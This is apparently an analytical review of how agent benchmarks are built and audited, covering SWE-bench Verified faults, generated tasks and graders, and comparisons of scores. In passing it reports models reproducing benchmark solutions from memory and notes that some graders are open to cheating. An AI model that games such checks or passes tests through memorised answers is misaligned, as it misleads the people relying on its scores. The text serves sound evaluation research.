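The harness can greatly affect a model's score on a single task. In one task, a product manager asks for a presentation based on transcripts, survey results and customer records from a two-day strategy meeting. GLM-5.1 satisfied 21 of 25 rubric items in the OpenClaw harness, 12 in Hermes and none in DeepAgent. Yet DeepAgent with GLM-5.1 was the best combination overall, which suggests that the zero came from a failure during the run rather than from an inability to make presentations.

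Expert rubrics can also be too strict. Tang and colleagues used a language-model agent to replace vague criteria, such as whether a calculation is correct, with precise ones, such as whether the answer equals a particular number. This makes grading more consistent, but it can penalise an agent that made a different and equally reasonable assumption, for example about whether to include returned goods in the sales total. The experts who reviewed the final rubrics had to catch such cases.

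Even in this benchmark, language models designed the folder structures, with some deliberate clutter, and wrote emails and meeting notes to go with documents from the public web. Experts reviewed the result for plausibility.

### Tasks rebuilt from real sessions

An expert who writes a task still has to guess what users will ask for. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *DuMateBench* from anonymised sessions on DuMate, an agent platform from the Chinese company Baidu. They chose one request from each session and restored the user's files to their state just before that request, so the agent under test can't see anything the original agent did afterwards.

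Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose the requests and reconstruct the files, and a model drafted the checks and rubrics. Human reviewers then kept a task only if it was faithful to the user's request, included the necessary files, revealed none of the original solution, and contained no private information. This left 200 tasks, about 80 per cent of which combine at least two kinds of work, such as searching the web and writing a report.

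Niu and colleagues also made the environment difficult to work in. Some of the software an agent needs is missing, the network fails from time to time, and the workspace contains irrelevant files. In one experiment, they used a program to add more and more distractors, including backups, old versions and files with conflicting values. Five harnesses running Opus 4.8 lost between 1.7 and 20.1 percentage points. Designers can therefore use a program to plant simple traps, such as an outdated copy of a spreadsheet. Experts are more useful for traps that depend on knowing the job, such as two sales figures that are both correct but follow different accounting rules.

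Baidu's DuMate agent with Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. DuMate came first with all four models in the study. Several of the researchers work for Baidu, and the tasks came from DuMate's users, who may have learned to give it the jobs it does well. An independent test on another platform's sessions would be better evidence that DuMate is the strongest agent.

The failures are probably more informative than the ranking. In one run, DuMate had to make 20 slides and an inspection report. It generated the slides, then spent the rest of its time checking whether anything overflowed by a few pixels, and reached the 30-minute limit before exporting any. It could do the individual steps but managed its time badly. In samples of 50 unsuccessful runs each, unfinished work accounted for 28 per cent of DuMate's failures and 32 per cent of Claude Code's.

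| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Workspace | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Authors' designs, plus 50 tasks from other benchmarks | Mock services and prepared files | 70.4% of general and dialogue tasks passed in all three trials |
| Workspace-Bench | Annotators' tasks based on workplace scenarios | Public and model-written files | About 60% of rubric items satisfied |
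| DuMateBench | Users' requests, which a model helped to rebuild and people checked | Files from real sessions | Average score of 0.85 |
| Toolathlon | Tasks by computer science researchers and students | Real applications | 38.6% of tasks passed |

The results in the last column aren't comparable. An agent that satisfies 60 per cent of the rubric items on every task might not complete any of the tasks.

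### Does human checking make a test valid?

SWE-bench Verified gives good reason to doubt the main argument for human-curated tasks, that people will catch the faults. SWE-bench, the collection of programming problems from GitHub, contained many problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three working independently on each, and kept 500. Claw-Eval's tasks get less review, from a single second author.

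OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a closer audit of 138 of those 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team confirmed any fault they found. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common flaw was a test that demanded one particular solution. In a problem about the code-checking tool Pylint, the test required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail. Other tests covered work that nobody had requested. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three.

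The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair problems are likely to end up in that group. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing problems this way will also tend to miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those easily.

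A fault rate of 16 per cent becomes more damaging as models improve. A model that solves half of the 500 problems fails 250, and at most a third of those failures come from the 82 faulty problems. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent by the time of the audit, which leaves about 96 failures, and faulty problems could account for as many as 82 of them. Researchers can then learn little from the benchmark about what the best models are unable to do.

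Human reviewers also could not prevent models from learning the answers, because the problems and their solutions were public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that was missing from the problem description but appeared in the software's later release notes.

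OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the full set. Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. People did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some of those may be broken too.

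Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If the 27 to 34 per cent of tasks that were broken had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 73 per cent, yet the best models had reached 80.3 per cent. Some of the tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. In other cases, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or seen the solution during training. Faults in a benchmark can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so adding a few points doesn't correct for them.

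The two audits' findings don't apply equally to every human-curated benchmark. Both versions of SWE-bench took their problems automatically from old projects. Programmers had written the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI regards this as a major source of the faults and calls for experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models. Claw-Eval already takes roughly this approach, although a task writer can still overlook a valid solution.

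Claw-Eval's own audit doesn't settle the question, because it sampled tasks from every group and mainly assessed their rubrics. OpenAI found so many faults because it concentrated on tasks that strong models had failed. Doing the same for Claw-Eval would take little work. Opus 4.6 failed 35 of the 199 general and dialogue tasks in all three trials, and a few experts could check whether it had actually done any of them correctly.

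Defenders of open benchmarks can reply that public inspection exposed the faults. OpenAI could examine SWE-bench problem by problem because the descriptions, tests and reference solutions were available to anyone. A private benchmark might have just as many faults and keep its reputation. This is a good argument for publishing tasks and graders, as Ye and colleagues have done. But someone still has to do the inspecting. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of progress for 18 months before OpenAI published its findings, and many people relied on the scores in the meantime.

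Models can also learn the answers to published tasks. For this reason, OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, as in its GDPVal benchmark of professional work. This protects the answers better, but outsiders then have to trust the company's own checks. One compromise would be to publish some of the tasks and let independent auditors inspect the rest in confidence.

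## How models generate tasks, workspaces and graders

Generation pipelines split task writing into stages, most of which are handled by language models. ClawGym mostly generates files for the agent to work on, while ClawEnvKit mostly generates data for mock services, so their graders are quite different.

### From a persona or a skill to a ClawGym task

Bai and colleagues begin some of ClawGym's tasks with an imaginary user. The pipeline draws a persona (someone's occupation, goals and working habits), one of 43 types of scenario, and a few basic operations from a list of 26, such as extracting data or running a script. Together these form a seed,

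$$z = (u, c, \mathcal{G}),$$

where $u$ is the persona, $c$ the scenario and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of operations. For the sales report in the first section, the seed might be a regional sales manager, monthly reporting, and the operations of finding files and processing tables. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, expands the seed into a detailed request. The persona and scenario make the request resemble something a person might want, and the operations keep it within the agent's abilities.

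Other tasks begin with a skill, a folder of instructions for doing a particular kind of job in OpenClaw. Bai and colleagues collected about 30,000 skills from ClawHub, an online library. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax summarised each one and rejected unsuitable ones, such as those that required login details or were too thinly described, leaving about 16,000. Each task combines one main skill, which sets the goal, with up to three supporting skills chosen at random. If the main skill is merging spreadsheets and a supporting skill is drafting emails, GPT-5 might write a request to merge the sales files and draft an email to the manager.

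A request that starts from a persona may sound natural but need something the workspace can't provide. Starting from skills instead produces a request that uses operations that exist, but a random combination of them may be a job nobody would want done.

GPT-5 next lists the files the task needs, giving each a path, a format and a description of its contents, and then writes the files. It gives tables explicit columns and values so a grader can calculate the right answer from them. GPT-5 also writes the grader. For the sales task, the grader could add up the amounts in the two source files and compare the result with the total in the merged file, so nobody has to enter the expected total by hand.

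An automated filter then removes weak tasks. It compares each new task with those already accepted and drops any that are too similar. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, rejects requests that are unclear or depend on imaginary software, and estimates how hard each remaining task is.

The filter also tests the grader. The grading code has to run without errors. The pipeline also runs it once on the untouched workspace and rejects the grader if it gives substantial marks, because those marks must be for something that was there from the start, such as the input files. GPT-5.4 then looks for requirements that the code doesn't check and for grading demands that aren't in the request, such as exact wording. It also looks for rubric items that repeat a code check, because they would count the same requirement twice.

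This process produced the 13,500 tasks. The filter doesn't include a trial run by an agent, which may be why human raters scored the tasks lowest on whether an agent could carry them out. Bai and colleagues used trial runs, along with review by people and a language model, to select 200 tasks for a separate benchmark, ClawGym-Bench.

### One request through ClawEnvKit

In ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues define an environment as

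$$E = (P, M, C),$$

where $P$ is the instruction, $M$ is the set of tools together with the audit log of their use, and $C$ is a list of weighted scoring rules. A user can request an environment in a single sentence. Suppose the sentence is "schedule a meeting and notify the attendees". The names and times in the following example are invented, but the steps and rules are ClawEnvKit's.

The request first goes to the parser, a single call to a language model that turns the sentence into a structured plan. The plan lists the mock services the task needs, here the calendar, the contact list and the mail server, sets a difficulty level, and breaks the request into units called intent atoms, which can be actions, objects or constraints. The actions here are creating an event and sending an email, the object is the attendee list, and a sensible constraint is that the agent must not delete existing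 events. Each atom has to be specific enough to check, so "organise the meeting well" would not qualify.

The generator then writes a task in which the user wants a one-hour project review with Dana, Luis and Mei on Thursday afternoon, at a time when the user is free, and wants each of them emailed the time. The fixtures are a calendar whose only free hour that afternoon starts at 14:00 and a contact list of five people. The agent gets tools to list, create and delete events, search contacts and send email.

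To avoid repetitive tasks in a large batch, the pipeline shuffles the order of the listed services, varies the action each task should focus on, and shows the model the names of the last ten tasks.

The generator also writes the scoring rules, choosing from 15 types of check. Six use the audit log to determine whether the agent called a certain action, whether a detail of the call equals or contains a given value, whether the agent made the call at least or exactly a given number of times, and whether it made several calls in the right order. Four examine the agent's closing message for required words, forbidden words, a text pattern or a minimum length. Another four examine files or run commands, for example to see whether a file exists or a set of software tests passes. The last is an LLM judge, which receives the closing message, a summary of the logged calls and a rubric.

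The scoring rules for the meeting could look like this:

| Weight | Evidence | What earns the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Audit log | The agent created a calendar event |
| 15% | Audit log | The event's start time contains "14:00" |
| 15% | Audit log | The agent sent an email |
| 15% | Closing message | The message mentions Dana, Luis and Mei |
| 25% | LLM judge | All three people were told the correct time |
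| 15% | LLM judge | The emails are clear and polite |

The judge accounts for 40 per cent of this score. Li and colleagues cap its share at 55 per cent, or 65 per cent for tasks that depend on files. A judge with 55 per cent of the weight leaves only 45 per cent to fixed rules, although they say that the cap keeps the majority of every score deterministic. In their three finished example tasks, the judge's share is 40, 45 and 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in ClawGym.

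A validator now examines the complete task file. It starts with 12 structural checks, which ordinary code can carry out:

| Requirement | A fault in the meeting task that would break it |
|---|---|
| The file has an identifier, a name, an instruction and scoring rules | The instruction is missing |
| There are at least three scoring rules | Only the event and the emails are scored |
| The weights add up to 1, give or take 0.05 | The weights add up to 0.9 |
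| Every rule uses one of the 15 check types and has the details it needs | The start-time rule doesn't include a time |
| The judge's weight is within the cap | The judge controls 70% of the score |
| There is at least one safety rule of a permitted type | Nothing is forbidden |
| Safety rules refer to actions that exist | The file forbids "remove_event", but the action is called "delete_event" |
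| Every service is in the library | The file uses a video-call service that nobody has built |
| Every tool matches a real function of its service | The file lists a tool called "book_room" |
| A task with several services has tools from at least two of them | All the tools belong to the calendar |
| No action is both forbidden and required | Sending email earns marks but breaks a safety rule |
| Every workspace file mentioned in the task is supplied | The instruction refers to an agenda that isn't there |

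These checks catch malformed files, but a well-formed file can still omit part of the request. The validator therefore also checks that the files cover each intent atom. Each action must have a tool and a scoring rule that tests it. Each object must appear in the fixtures, the instruction or the judge's rubric. Each constraint must have a safety or scoring rule that enforces it. The meeting task would fail this check if the generator had omitted the rule against deleting events.

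The last check is feasibility. A language model reads the task and looks for anything that makes it impossible, such as a scoring rule that depends on information the agent can't get. It might find that Luis is missing from the contact list, which would leave the agent without his address. This check is weaker than the pilot runs in Claw-Eval because no agent attempts the task. If a task fails any of the checks, ClawEnvKit regenerates it up to three times, then drops it.

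The accepted file contains the instruction, the fixtures, the tools, the scoring rules and the safety rules. One of the finished tasks that Li and colleagues publish resembles the meeting example. The agent has to list a week's events, look up the attendees from outside the company and email each a reminder. The workspace has six events, six contacts and two old emails, and the agent must not delete any events. Sending a single email earns the full 15 per cent for sending reminders, so the judge has to check whether any attendees were missed.

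To build their benchmark, Li and colleagues looked up which services each of the 104 Claw-Eval tasks used and generated ten new tasks for each. They did not reuse Claw-Eval's instructions, rubrics or solutions.

### Why checks are easier to write than a changing world

Researchers have traditionally described a training environment by listing its possible states and the rule that leads from one state to the next. This works for a board game but not for an agent that reads email and writes free text, because such an agent could meet a practically unlimited number of situations. Li and colleagues point out that the software behind these situations is still quite small. It consists of a few databases, which start with known data and change only when the agent calls a service.

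The code of the mock services determines how each call changes the data, which is the rule $\mathcal{F}$ in the notation of the first section. The model that writes the task therefore only needs to specify what the agent should have done by the end.

To grade the meeting task by comparing complete final states, the model would have to predict every acceptable version of the calendar and mailbox, allowing for automatically assigned event numbers, different wordings of an email, and failed calls that had to be repeated. A rule that checks for a new event starting at 14:00 doesn't require these predictions.

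The rule is easier to write partly because it tests less. An agent that booked the meeting at 14:00 and then mistakenly booked it again at 16:00 would still earn the marks. ClawGym's graders check the final files, which is more demanding but manageable because a short program can calculate what a merged table should contain.

ClawEnvKit loses its advantage when a task needs a service that isn't in the library, because the model then has to write the service as well, including the code that changes its data. The pipeline therefore starts the new service, tests its functions and asks the user to confirm the design before adding the service to the library.

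The generator must also work out the right answer. Suppose it put an appointment from 13:30 to 14:30 in the user's calendar, then wrote scoring rules that required a meeting at 14:00. An agent that read the calendar correctly would lose marks, but the task would still pass all 12 structural checks and the coverage check. A model might spot the clash during the feasibility check, but only if it worked out the free hours for itself.

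### When one misunderstanding runs through the whole task

A slip like the forgotten appointment creates a contradiction that a good reviewer might find. A misunderstanding that affects the instruction, the data and the answer in the same way is harder to find.

A ClawGym request might ask for the month's net sales, which normally means sales after returns. GPT-5 writes the request, the files and the grader. If it wrongly takes "net sales" to mean the total of the sales column, it may create a table with columns for sales and returns but write a grader that ignores the returns. The request would still look clear, the files would be complete, the code would run, and an untouched workspace would earn no marks. But the grader would fail an agent that correctly subtracts the returns and pass one that makes GPT-5's mistake.

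Most of the checks in both pipelines look for disagreement between the parts of a task, so they can miss a misunderstanding that all the parts share. Consistency ratings can miss it too. The human raters in the study by Bai and colleagues gave an average of 4.36 out of 5 for how well the files matched the requests, but a misunderstanding common to both might not have lowered that rating.

A reviewer can find such an error only by working out the correct answer independently. GPT-5.4 reviews ClawGym's graders and may define net sales correctly even if GPT-5 did not. But the two models come from the same company and may well have learned some of the same mistakes. People share misunderstandings too, and the second author who reviews each Claw-Eval task may have the same ones as the first. But a model's misconception can affect more tasks than one person's, because it can recur in any of thousands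 of tasks that involve the same idea.

These errors can also distort comparisons between agents. An agent that runs on the same model that generated the test is more likely to share that model's misreadings and get credit for them.

### Starting from real files

Several systems from 2026 reduce the problem by basing tasks on material that the generating model didn't invent. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) presents WorkForge, in which experts first describe how work in their field is done. Each description, called a blueprint, covers the steps, the sources needed, the decisions and the final product. A teacher's blueprint might explain how to compare students' answers with a reference answer, group the mistakes, and write an explanation for each group. Because the blueprint names no particular school or test, WorkForge can use it for many tasks.

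An agent then searches the web for suitable files and assembles them into a workspace, keeping their original folder structure. Another stage profiles the workspace, recording each file's purpose, the layout of the tables, and facts a grader could check. A model uses the blueprint and this profile to write the instruction, along with a solution plan that the tested agent never sees.

WorkForge checks the main factual claims in this hidden plan against the files before writing the grader. If the plan relies on a column of returns, for example, the column has to exist. This should catch many invented facts, but not necessarily a misunderstanding of what net sales are, because a wrong calculation can still use only figures from real files.

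WorkForge has produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields, with an average of about 42 files per workspace. Its developers tested what the real files add by building pairs of workspaces from the same blueprints, one with files from the web and one with files written by a language model. The versions with web files had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, but they were still far smaller than the workspaces in Workspace-Bench. The comparison measured only the workspaces' size and variety, so it doesn't show whether the tasks are sound.

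A second experiment tested the graders by using them to select training data. The researchers chose three sets of 1,000 agent runs, one using code checks, one using an LLM judge and one using the average of both, and trained a model on each. The models scored 14.9, 15.6 and 22.1 respectively on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The combined grader was clearly the best selector here, although the sets may also have differed in other ways, such as the length of the runs. Neither experiment isolates the value of checking the hidden plan. To measure that, the researchers would need to generate tasks with and without the check and have experts count the errors.

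GraphForge, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, introduced, also collects real files but pays more attention to how they relate. It starts from O*NET, an American database of occupations and the tasks they involve. According to Su and colleagues, models that invent tasks freely tend to return to the same common jobs and generic requests. GraphForge counters this by choosing seeds that differ from those it already has. The value of a new seed $s$ is

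$$\Delta(s) = \sum_{d} \frac{1}{1 + n_d(s)},$$

where $d$ runs over four features (the occupation, the type of task, the way of working and the type of input file) and $n_d(s)$ is the number of earlier seeds that share the feature with $s$. A seed that is new in every respect has a value of 4. If three earlier seeds have the same occupation but the other features are new, the value falls to 3.25.

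For each seed, an agent finds a real case with public documents and downloads the files, some essential to the task and others plausible distractors. A model then builds an evidence graph. Each node records a fact and its source file, and each link records that one fact is needed to interpret or calculate another. In a task about sales commissions, one node might hold the commission rate from a contract and another the March sales from a spreadsheet. The two would be linked because the commission depends on both.

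The model derives the instruction and rubric from this graph. Every positive rubric item points to the relevant nodes and states how to check the requirement. The judge sees these pointers, called anchors, but the tested agent doesn't. A strong model then attempts the task once, and a revision agent compares the attempt with the files and corrects the instruction or rubric if needed.

Su and colleagues generated 3,638 tasks this way. For training, they kept the 2,153 on which the strong model scored above 0.90. Like Claw-Eval's pilot runs, this threshold can remove sound but difficult tasks along with broken ones.

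To test the anchors, the researchers took 462 further tasks with up to four attempts at each by a model they had already trained. They selected one attempt per task in three different ways and trained the model further on each selection. The table gives the change in the model's score in two harnesses per benchmark:

| How the attempt was selected | Workspace-Bench-Lite | SpreadsheetBench II | GDPVal (rating points) |
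|---|---|---|---|
| By a judge with anchors | +4.0, +4.0 | +1.0, +0.9 | +7.2, +11.0 |
| By a judge without anchors | +2.5, +1.7 | −1.8, 0.0 | +34.1, +25.3 |
| At random | +1.1, +2.8 | −0.3, −3.1 | −9.0, −9.5 |

Anchors did better on the first two benchmarks and worse on GDPVal, where Su and colleagues consider the differences too noisy to interpret. They also describe random selection as consistently the weakest, but it beat the judge without anchors in two of the six comparisons. The results give some support to using anchors to choose good attempts, but they don't show that the evidence graph makes the tasks themselves more accurate.

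Another experiment suggests that the usefulness of anchors depends on how well the judge checks the material they point to. When the researchers deleted a worksheet that a rubric item referred to, the score for that item fell by 0.377 on average while the scores for other items barely changed, so the judge was looking in the right place. When they altered numbers instead, the score fell by only 0.022, because the judge usually failed to detect the wrong figures.

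### Attempting the task to find its faults

GraphForge makes one round of corrections based on a trial run, whereas *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is built around repeated correction. Its pipeline also starts from O*NET occupations and searches the web for real documents, keeping a record of those it has used so that later tasks don't reuse them. A model then writes whatever else the task needs, such as a covering memo or a missing table, followed by the request and a rubric with 42 items on average.

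A separate agent attempts the task with only the request, the files and its tools, and a judge scores the result item by item. Whenever an item doesn't get full marks, a model decides where the fault lies:

- The agent is at fault if the requirement was reasonable and the agent failed to meet it.
- The rubric is at fault if it contradicts the files, misreads the request or is too strict.
- The task is at fault if, for example, the request refers to information that the files don't contain.

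An item can have more than one of these causes. WorkGenesis repairs the rubric, the request or the model-written files when they caused the problem, but it leaves the agent's own failures alone and never changes the real documents. It then rescores the revised task and repeats the process until the judge finds no more faults in the task or rubric. If the same rubric item is still faulty after three rounds, the pipeline discards the task and starts again.

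In the first version of a task, the pipeline found an average of 1.66 items with a rubric fault and 0.92 with a task fault, or at most 2.6 faulty items out of 42. After three rounds, both figures were zero. Zhu, Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works. It shows that the pipeline can repair the faults it finds, but not that it finds them all, because the same pipeline counts the faults and accepts a task only when the count is zero. Independent experts could provide a better test by looking for remaining faults in the 20,000 accepted tasks, which cover 65 occupations.

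Trial runs are good at finding impossible demands. If the request mentions an appendix that doesn't exist, the agent will fail the related items and the audit will probably trace the failure back to the request. Trial runs are more likely to miss mistakes that the rubric and the agent share, because the audit examines only the items on which the agent lost marks. WorkGenesis uses one model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, for every part of the process, including the trial run. If GLM-5.2 misinterprets "net sales" when writing the rubric, it may well make the same mistake when doing the task. The wrong answer then gets full marks and isn't audited. Using another company's model for the trial run would make such mistakes easier to find.

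### Separating the answer from the grader

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the risk of letting one model write everything. The system generates tasks for computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate it with mouse and keyboard actions. Wang and colleagues argue that when the same model prepares the correct result and writes the grader, the grader tends to check whether the model's preparation steps took place instead of whether the task is complete.

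CUA-Gym therefore splits the work between two agents. Suppose the task is to archive every unread message from a landlord. The generator agent sets up one mailbox as it should look before the task and another as it should look after. The discriminator agent sees the task and both mailboxes, but not the programs that produced them. It writes a grader that awards a score between 0 and 1, perhaps by checking that the landlord's unread messages are in the archive and that no other messages have moved.

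A third agent coordinates the two and sends them back to work until the grader can distinguish the finished mailbox from the original, among other conditions. Models then cast several votes on whether each task is clear, feasible and open to cheating, and a strong model attempts the task to confirm that it can be solved and that the grader rewards the solution.

With this division, two agents read the task. If the generator overlooked messages from the landlord's second address, the discriminator might notice that the finished mailbox doesn't match the request. However, the two agents aren't fully independent, since the discriminator can see the generator's result and might adopt its interpretation. They may also misread the task in the same way, particularly if they run on the same model.

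Most of CUA-Gym's applications are also imitations. Language-model agents planned, programmed and tested 94 mock web applications, modelled on products for communication, office work, shopping and other uses. The generator can load any data into them, a technique called state injection. The same mail program can start with an empty inbox, messages about an approaching deadline or a backlog of hundreds of emails, and each starting point supports different tasks without changing the program. Sessions are isolated, so many agents can use one application without affecting each other's data. CUA-Gym also includes 16 desktop applications, for a total of 110 environments and 32,112 tasks.

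Wang and colleagues tested whether the variety of applications matters by training one model on 3,000 successful runs from 10 environments and another on 3,000 from 80. The model trained on 80 environments scored modestly higher on an outside benchmark. Doubling the runs from those 80 environments to 6,000 produced a larger improvement. They conclude that variety produces gains that more runs alone can't match, but they would need a model trained on 6,000 runs from the 10 environments to show this.

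The evidence for separating the two agents is less direct. Wang and colleagues trained models on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks and saw steady improvement, without the instability that exploitable graders often cause. That is encouraging, but the same might have happened without the separation. Researchers could test this by generating the same tasks with one agent and with two, then having people work out the answers from the request and the starting data alone. Comparing how often the graders in each version reject correct human answers would directly measure how much the second agent helps. The same test would also work well for ClawGym and ClawEnvKit, and a few hundred tasks would probably be enough.

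## Are generated tasks as good as human-written ones?

Li and colleagues claim that ClawEnvKit's tasks match or exceed human-written ones in coherence and clarity, at 1/13,800 of the cost. If they are right, there is little reason to keep paying people to write tests for agents. They compared two sets of generated tasks, Auto-ClawEval (1,040 tasks) and Auto-ClawEval-Mini (a separate set of 104), with 104 tasks from an early version of Claw-Eval.

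### The quality ratings

| | Claw-Eval (104 tasks) | Auto-ClawEval (1,040) | Auto-ClawEval-Mini (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coherence (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.54 | 3.52 |

A task is valid if every check in it can run and the weights add up to 1. ClawEnvKit discards tasks that fail its structural checks, so the rest automatically score 100 per cent. Claw-Eval also scores 100 per cent, but it uses a different file format, and Li and colleagues could apply only shallow checks to it. Both scores show that the files work, which is a minimal requirement for a benchmark.

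For coherence, an LLM judge rated whether the workspace supplies everything the request needs and whether the scoring rules test what the user wants. The judge couldn't properly assess Claw-Eval's scoring rules because Ye and colleagues put them into grading code for each task, which it couldn't inspect. ClawEnvKit's tasks list their tools and scoring rules openly. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the 0.08 gap to this difference, so it may reflect only how easy each format was to read. Ye and colleagues have published their graders, and giving the judge that code would have made the comparison much fairer.

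The judge's coherence score of 0.59 is also rather low in itself, even though every generated task had already passed ClawEnvKit's own tests that its parts fit together.

The clarity ratings are more comparable because the judge needed only the instruction. But the two sets of 104 tasks differ by only 0.14 points. If the ratings of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible on a five-point scale, two equally clear sets of this size could differ by 0.2 by chance. A language model may also prefer instructions written by another language model. And clearer instructions aren't always better, since real users often make vague requests and a good agent has to work out what they mean.

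### What human reviewers thought of generated tasks

*WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate generated tasks. The WorkBorne pipeline builds each task around two sets of real files from the web, one a worker might start from and one that illustrates the intended result. In one task, the starting material is a software library that schedules reviews, and the illustration is a flashcard application. The agent has to adapt the scheduling to the application so that each card comes up at the right time. Claude Opus 4.6 finds the connection between the two sets of files, then writes the instruction and the rubric.

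Zhou and colleagues compared WorkBorne with two simpler pipelines. The "instruction-first" pipeline writes a request and then creates a workspace to suit it. The "input-only" pipeline gives a model real files and asks for a task that uses them, without any example of the result. All three pipelines started from the same collection of skills. The researchers picked 50 skills at random and took one task per pipeline for each, giving 150 tasks in 50 matched groups of three.

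Two experts read every instruction and inspected every starting workspace. They didn't know which pipeline had produced a task or how well an agent had done on it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Quality rated | WorkBorne | Input-only | Instruction-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | 4.21 | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| Realism and coherence of the workspace | 4.46 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
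| Fit between instruction and workspace | 4.35 | 3.71 | 4.08 |

Real files made the workspace much more realistic, but in the input-only pipeline the request fitted the workspace less well. This makes sense, because a model that invents the files can supply exactly what its request mentions. ClawEnvKit also has a model write both the request and the matching data. If its tasks resemble the instruction-first ones, their parts agree well but are less realistic. Li and colleagues measured agreement but not realism, so their choice of measures probably favours generated tasks.

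The experts also rated the rubrics of the 50 WorkBorne tasks, giving average scores of 4.36 for covering the requirements, 4.48 for correctness and 4.22 for whether someone could verify each item. Between 8 and 16 per cent of the individual ratings were below 4. The experts didn't rate rubrics from the other two pipelines, so these scores can't be compared across pipelines.

This design is better than using an LLM judge that sees only one side's scoring rules, but it has weaknesses. Instruction-first workspaces averaged about 11 files, compared with 283 for input-only and 347 for WorkBorne, so an expert could often have guessed that a task was instruction-first. The experts also read the tasks without doing them, and some faults become obvious only when someone works out the answer. Most importantly, Zhou and colleagues included no human-written tasks, so their study ranks ways of generating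 tasks but doesn't test whether the best of them is as good as a person.

### Do better models get better scores?

A useful benchmark should also separate strong agents from weak ones. Five models appear in the published results of both benchmarks, although not in the same harness:

| Model | Claw-Eval, general tasks | Auto-ClawEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
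| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 58.8 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.8 | 49.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 71.8 | 49.4 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models is almost the same on both benchmarks, 9.5 points on Claw-Eval and 9.4 on Auto-ClawEval. The same three models also score above the other two on both, though GPT-5.4 moves from third on Claw-Eval to first on Auto-ClawEval. This is modest evidence in favour of the generated tasks, because meaningless tasks would be unlikely to reproduce so much of the order.

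Scores on Auto-ClawEval are about 20 to 28 points lower. Li and colleagues take the low completion rates as a sign that the benchmark can still measure progress. That is true only if a competent agent could earn the points that the tested agents missed. Some of those points may depend on unclear or faulty rules, and testing a human expert on the same tasks would help to show how many.

GPT-5-nano's lead over the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 (54.9 against 52.4) is still surprising. It also led on the smaller set of 104 tasks, 55.7 to 52.1, so an unlucky selection of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the result. The safety gate explains why GPT-5-nano came out ahead, but not why the two models' completion scores were so close.

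There are several possible reasons for the tie. The tasks may require actions so simple that a small model can do them as well as a large one. Li and colleagues also limited each response to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could cut off reports from a model that writes at length. Some scoring rules also penalise thoroughness. In one published task, the agent reviews a team's to-do list and gets 10 per cent of the marks if its report doesn't contain the word "deleted". An agent that told the user it had deleted nothing would lose those marks. Or GPT-5-nano may be good at this kind of work. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but reading the runs in which GPT-5-nano beat Opus might help.

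Every model scored 100.0 for robustness, so the measure doesn't separate them. Part of the reason is that a run automatically gets full marks if no errors occur. Li and colleagues inject errors only into the mock services, and about 270 of the 1,040 tasks don't use those services. In the other tasks, if each call independently has a 25 per cent chance of being affected, an agent that makes five calls has a 24 per cent chance of meeting no injected error. But agents must still have recovered from practically every error in the remaining runs for the average to reach 100.0.

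### The 52 runs that Li and colleagues inspected

Li and colleagues also looked for cases in which an agent did a task correctly but scored low because the grader didn't recognise its approach. They read all 52 runs that had at least ten tool calls and a score below 0.4, since a low score after that much work might be a grading error.

| Cause of the low score | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent used a wrong parameter name and the service rejected the call | 43 |
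| The agent didn't retry after an injected error | 5 |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 4 |
| The grader penalised a valid solution | 0 |

They conclude that grading errors are not a source of noise in Auto-ClawEval, but the inspection supports a narrower conclusion. Even in a random sample of 52 runs, finding no wrongly penalised solutions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The sample was also far from random. It would have missed an agent that did a job correctly in four calls but lost marks because of its wording, or one that deserved 0.9 but got 0.6.

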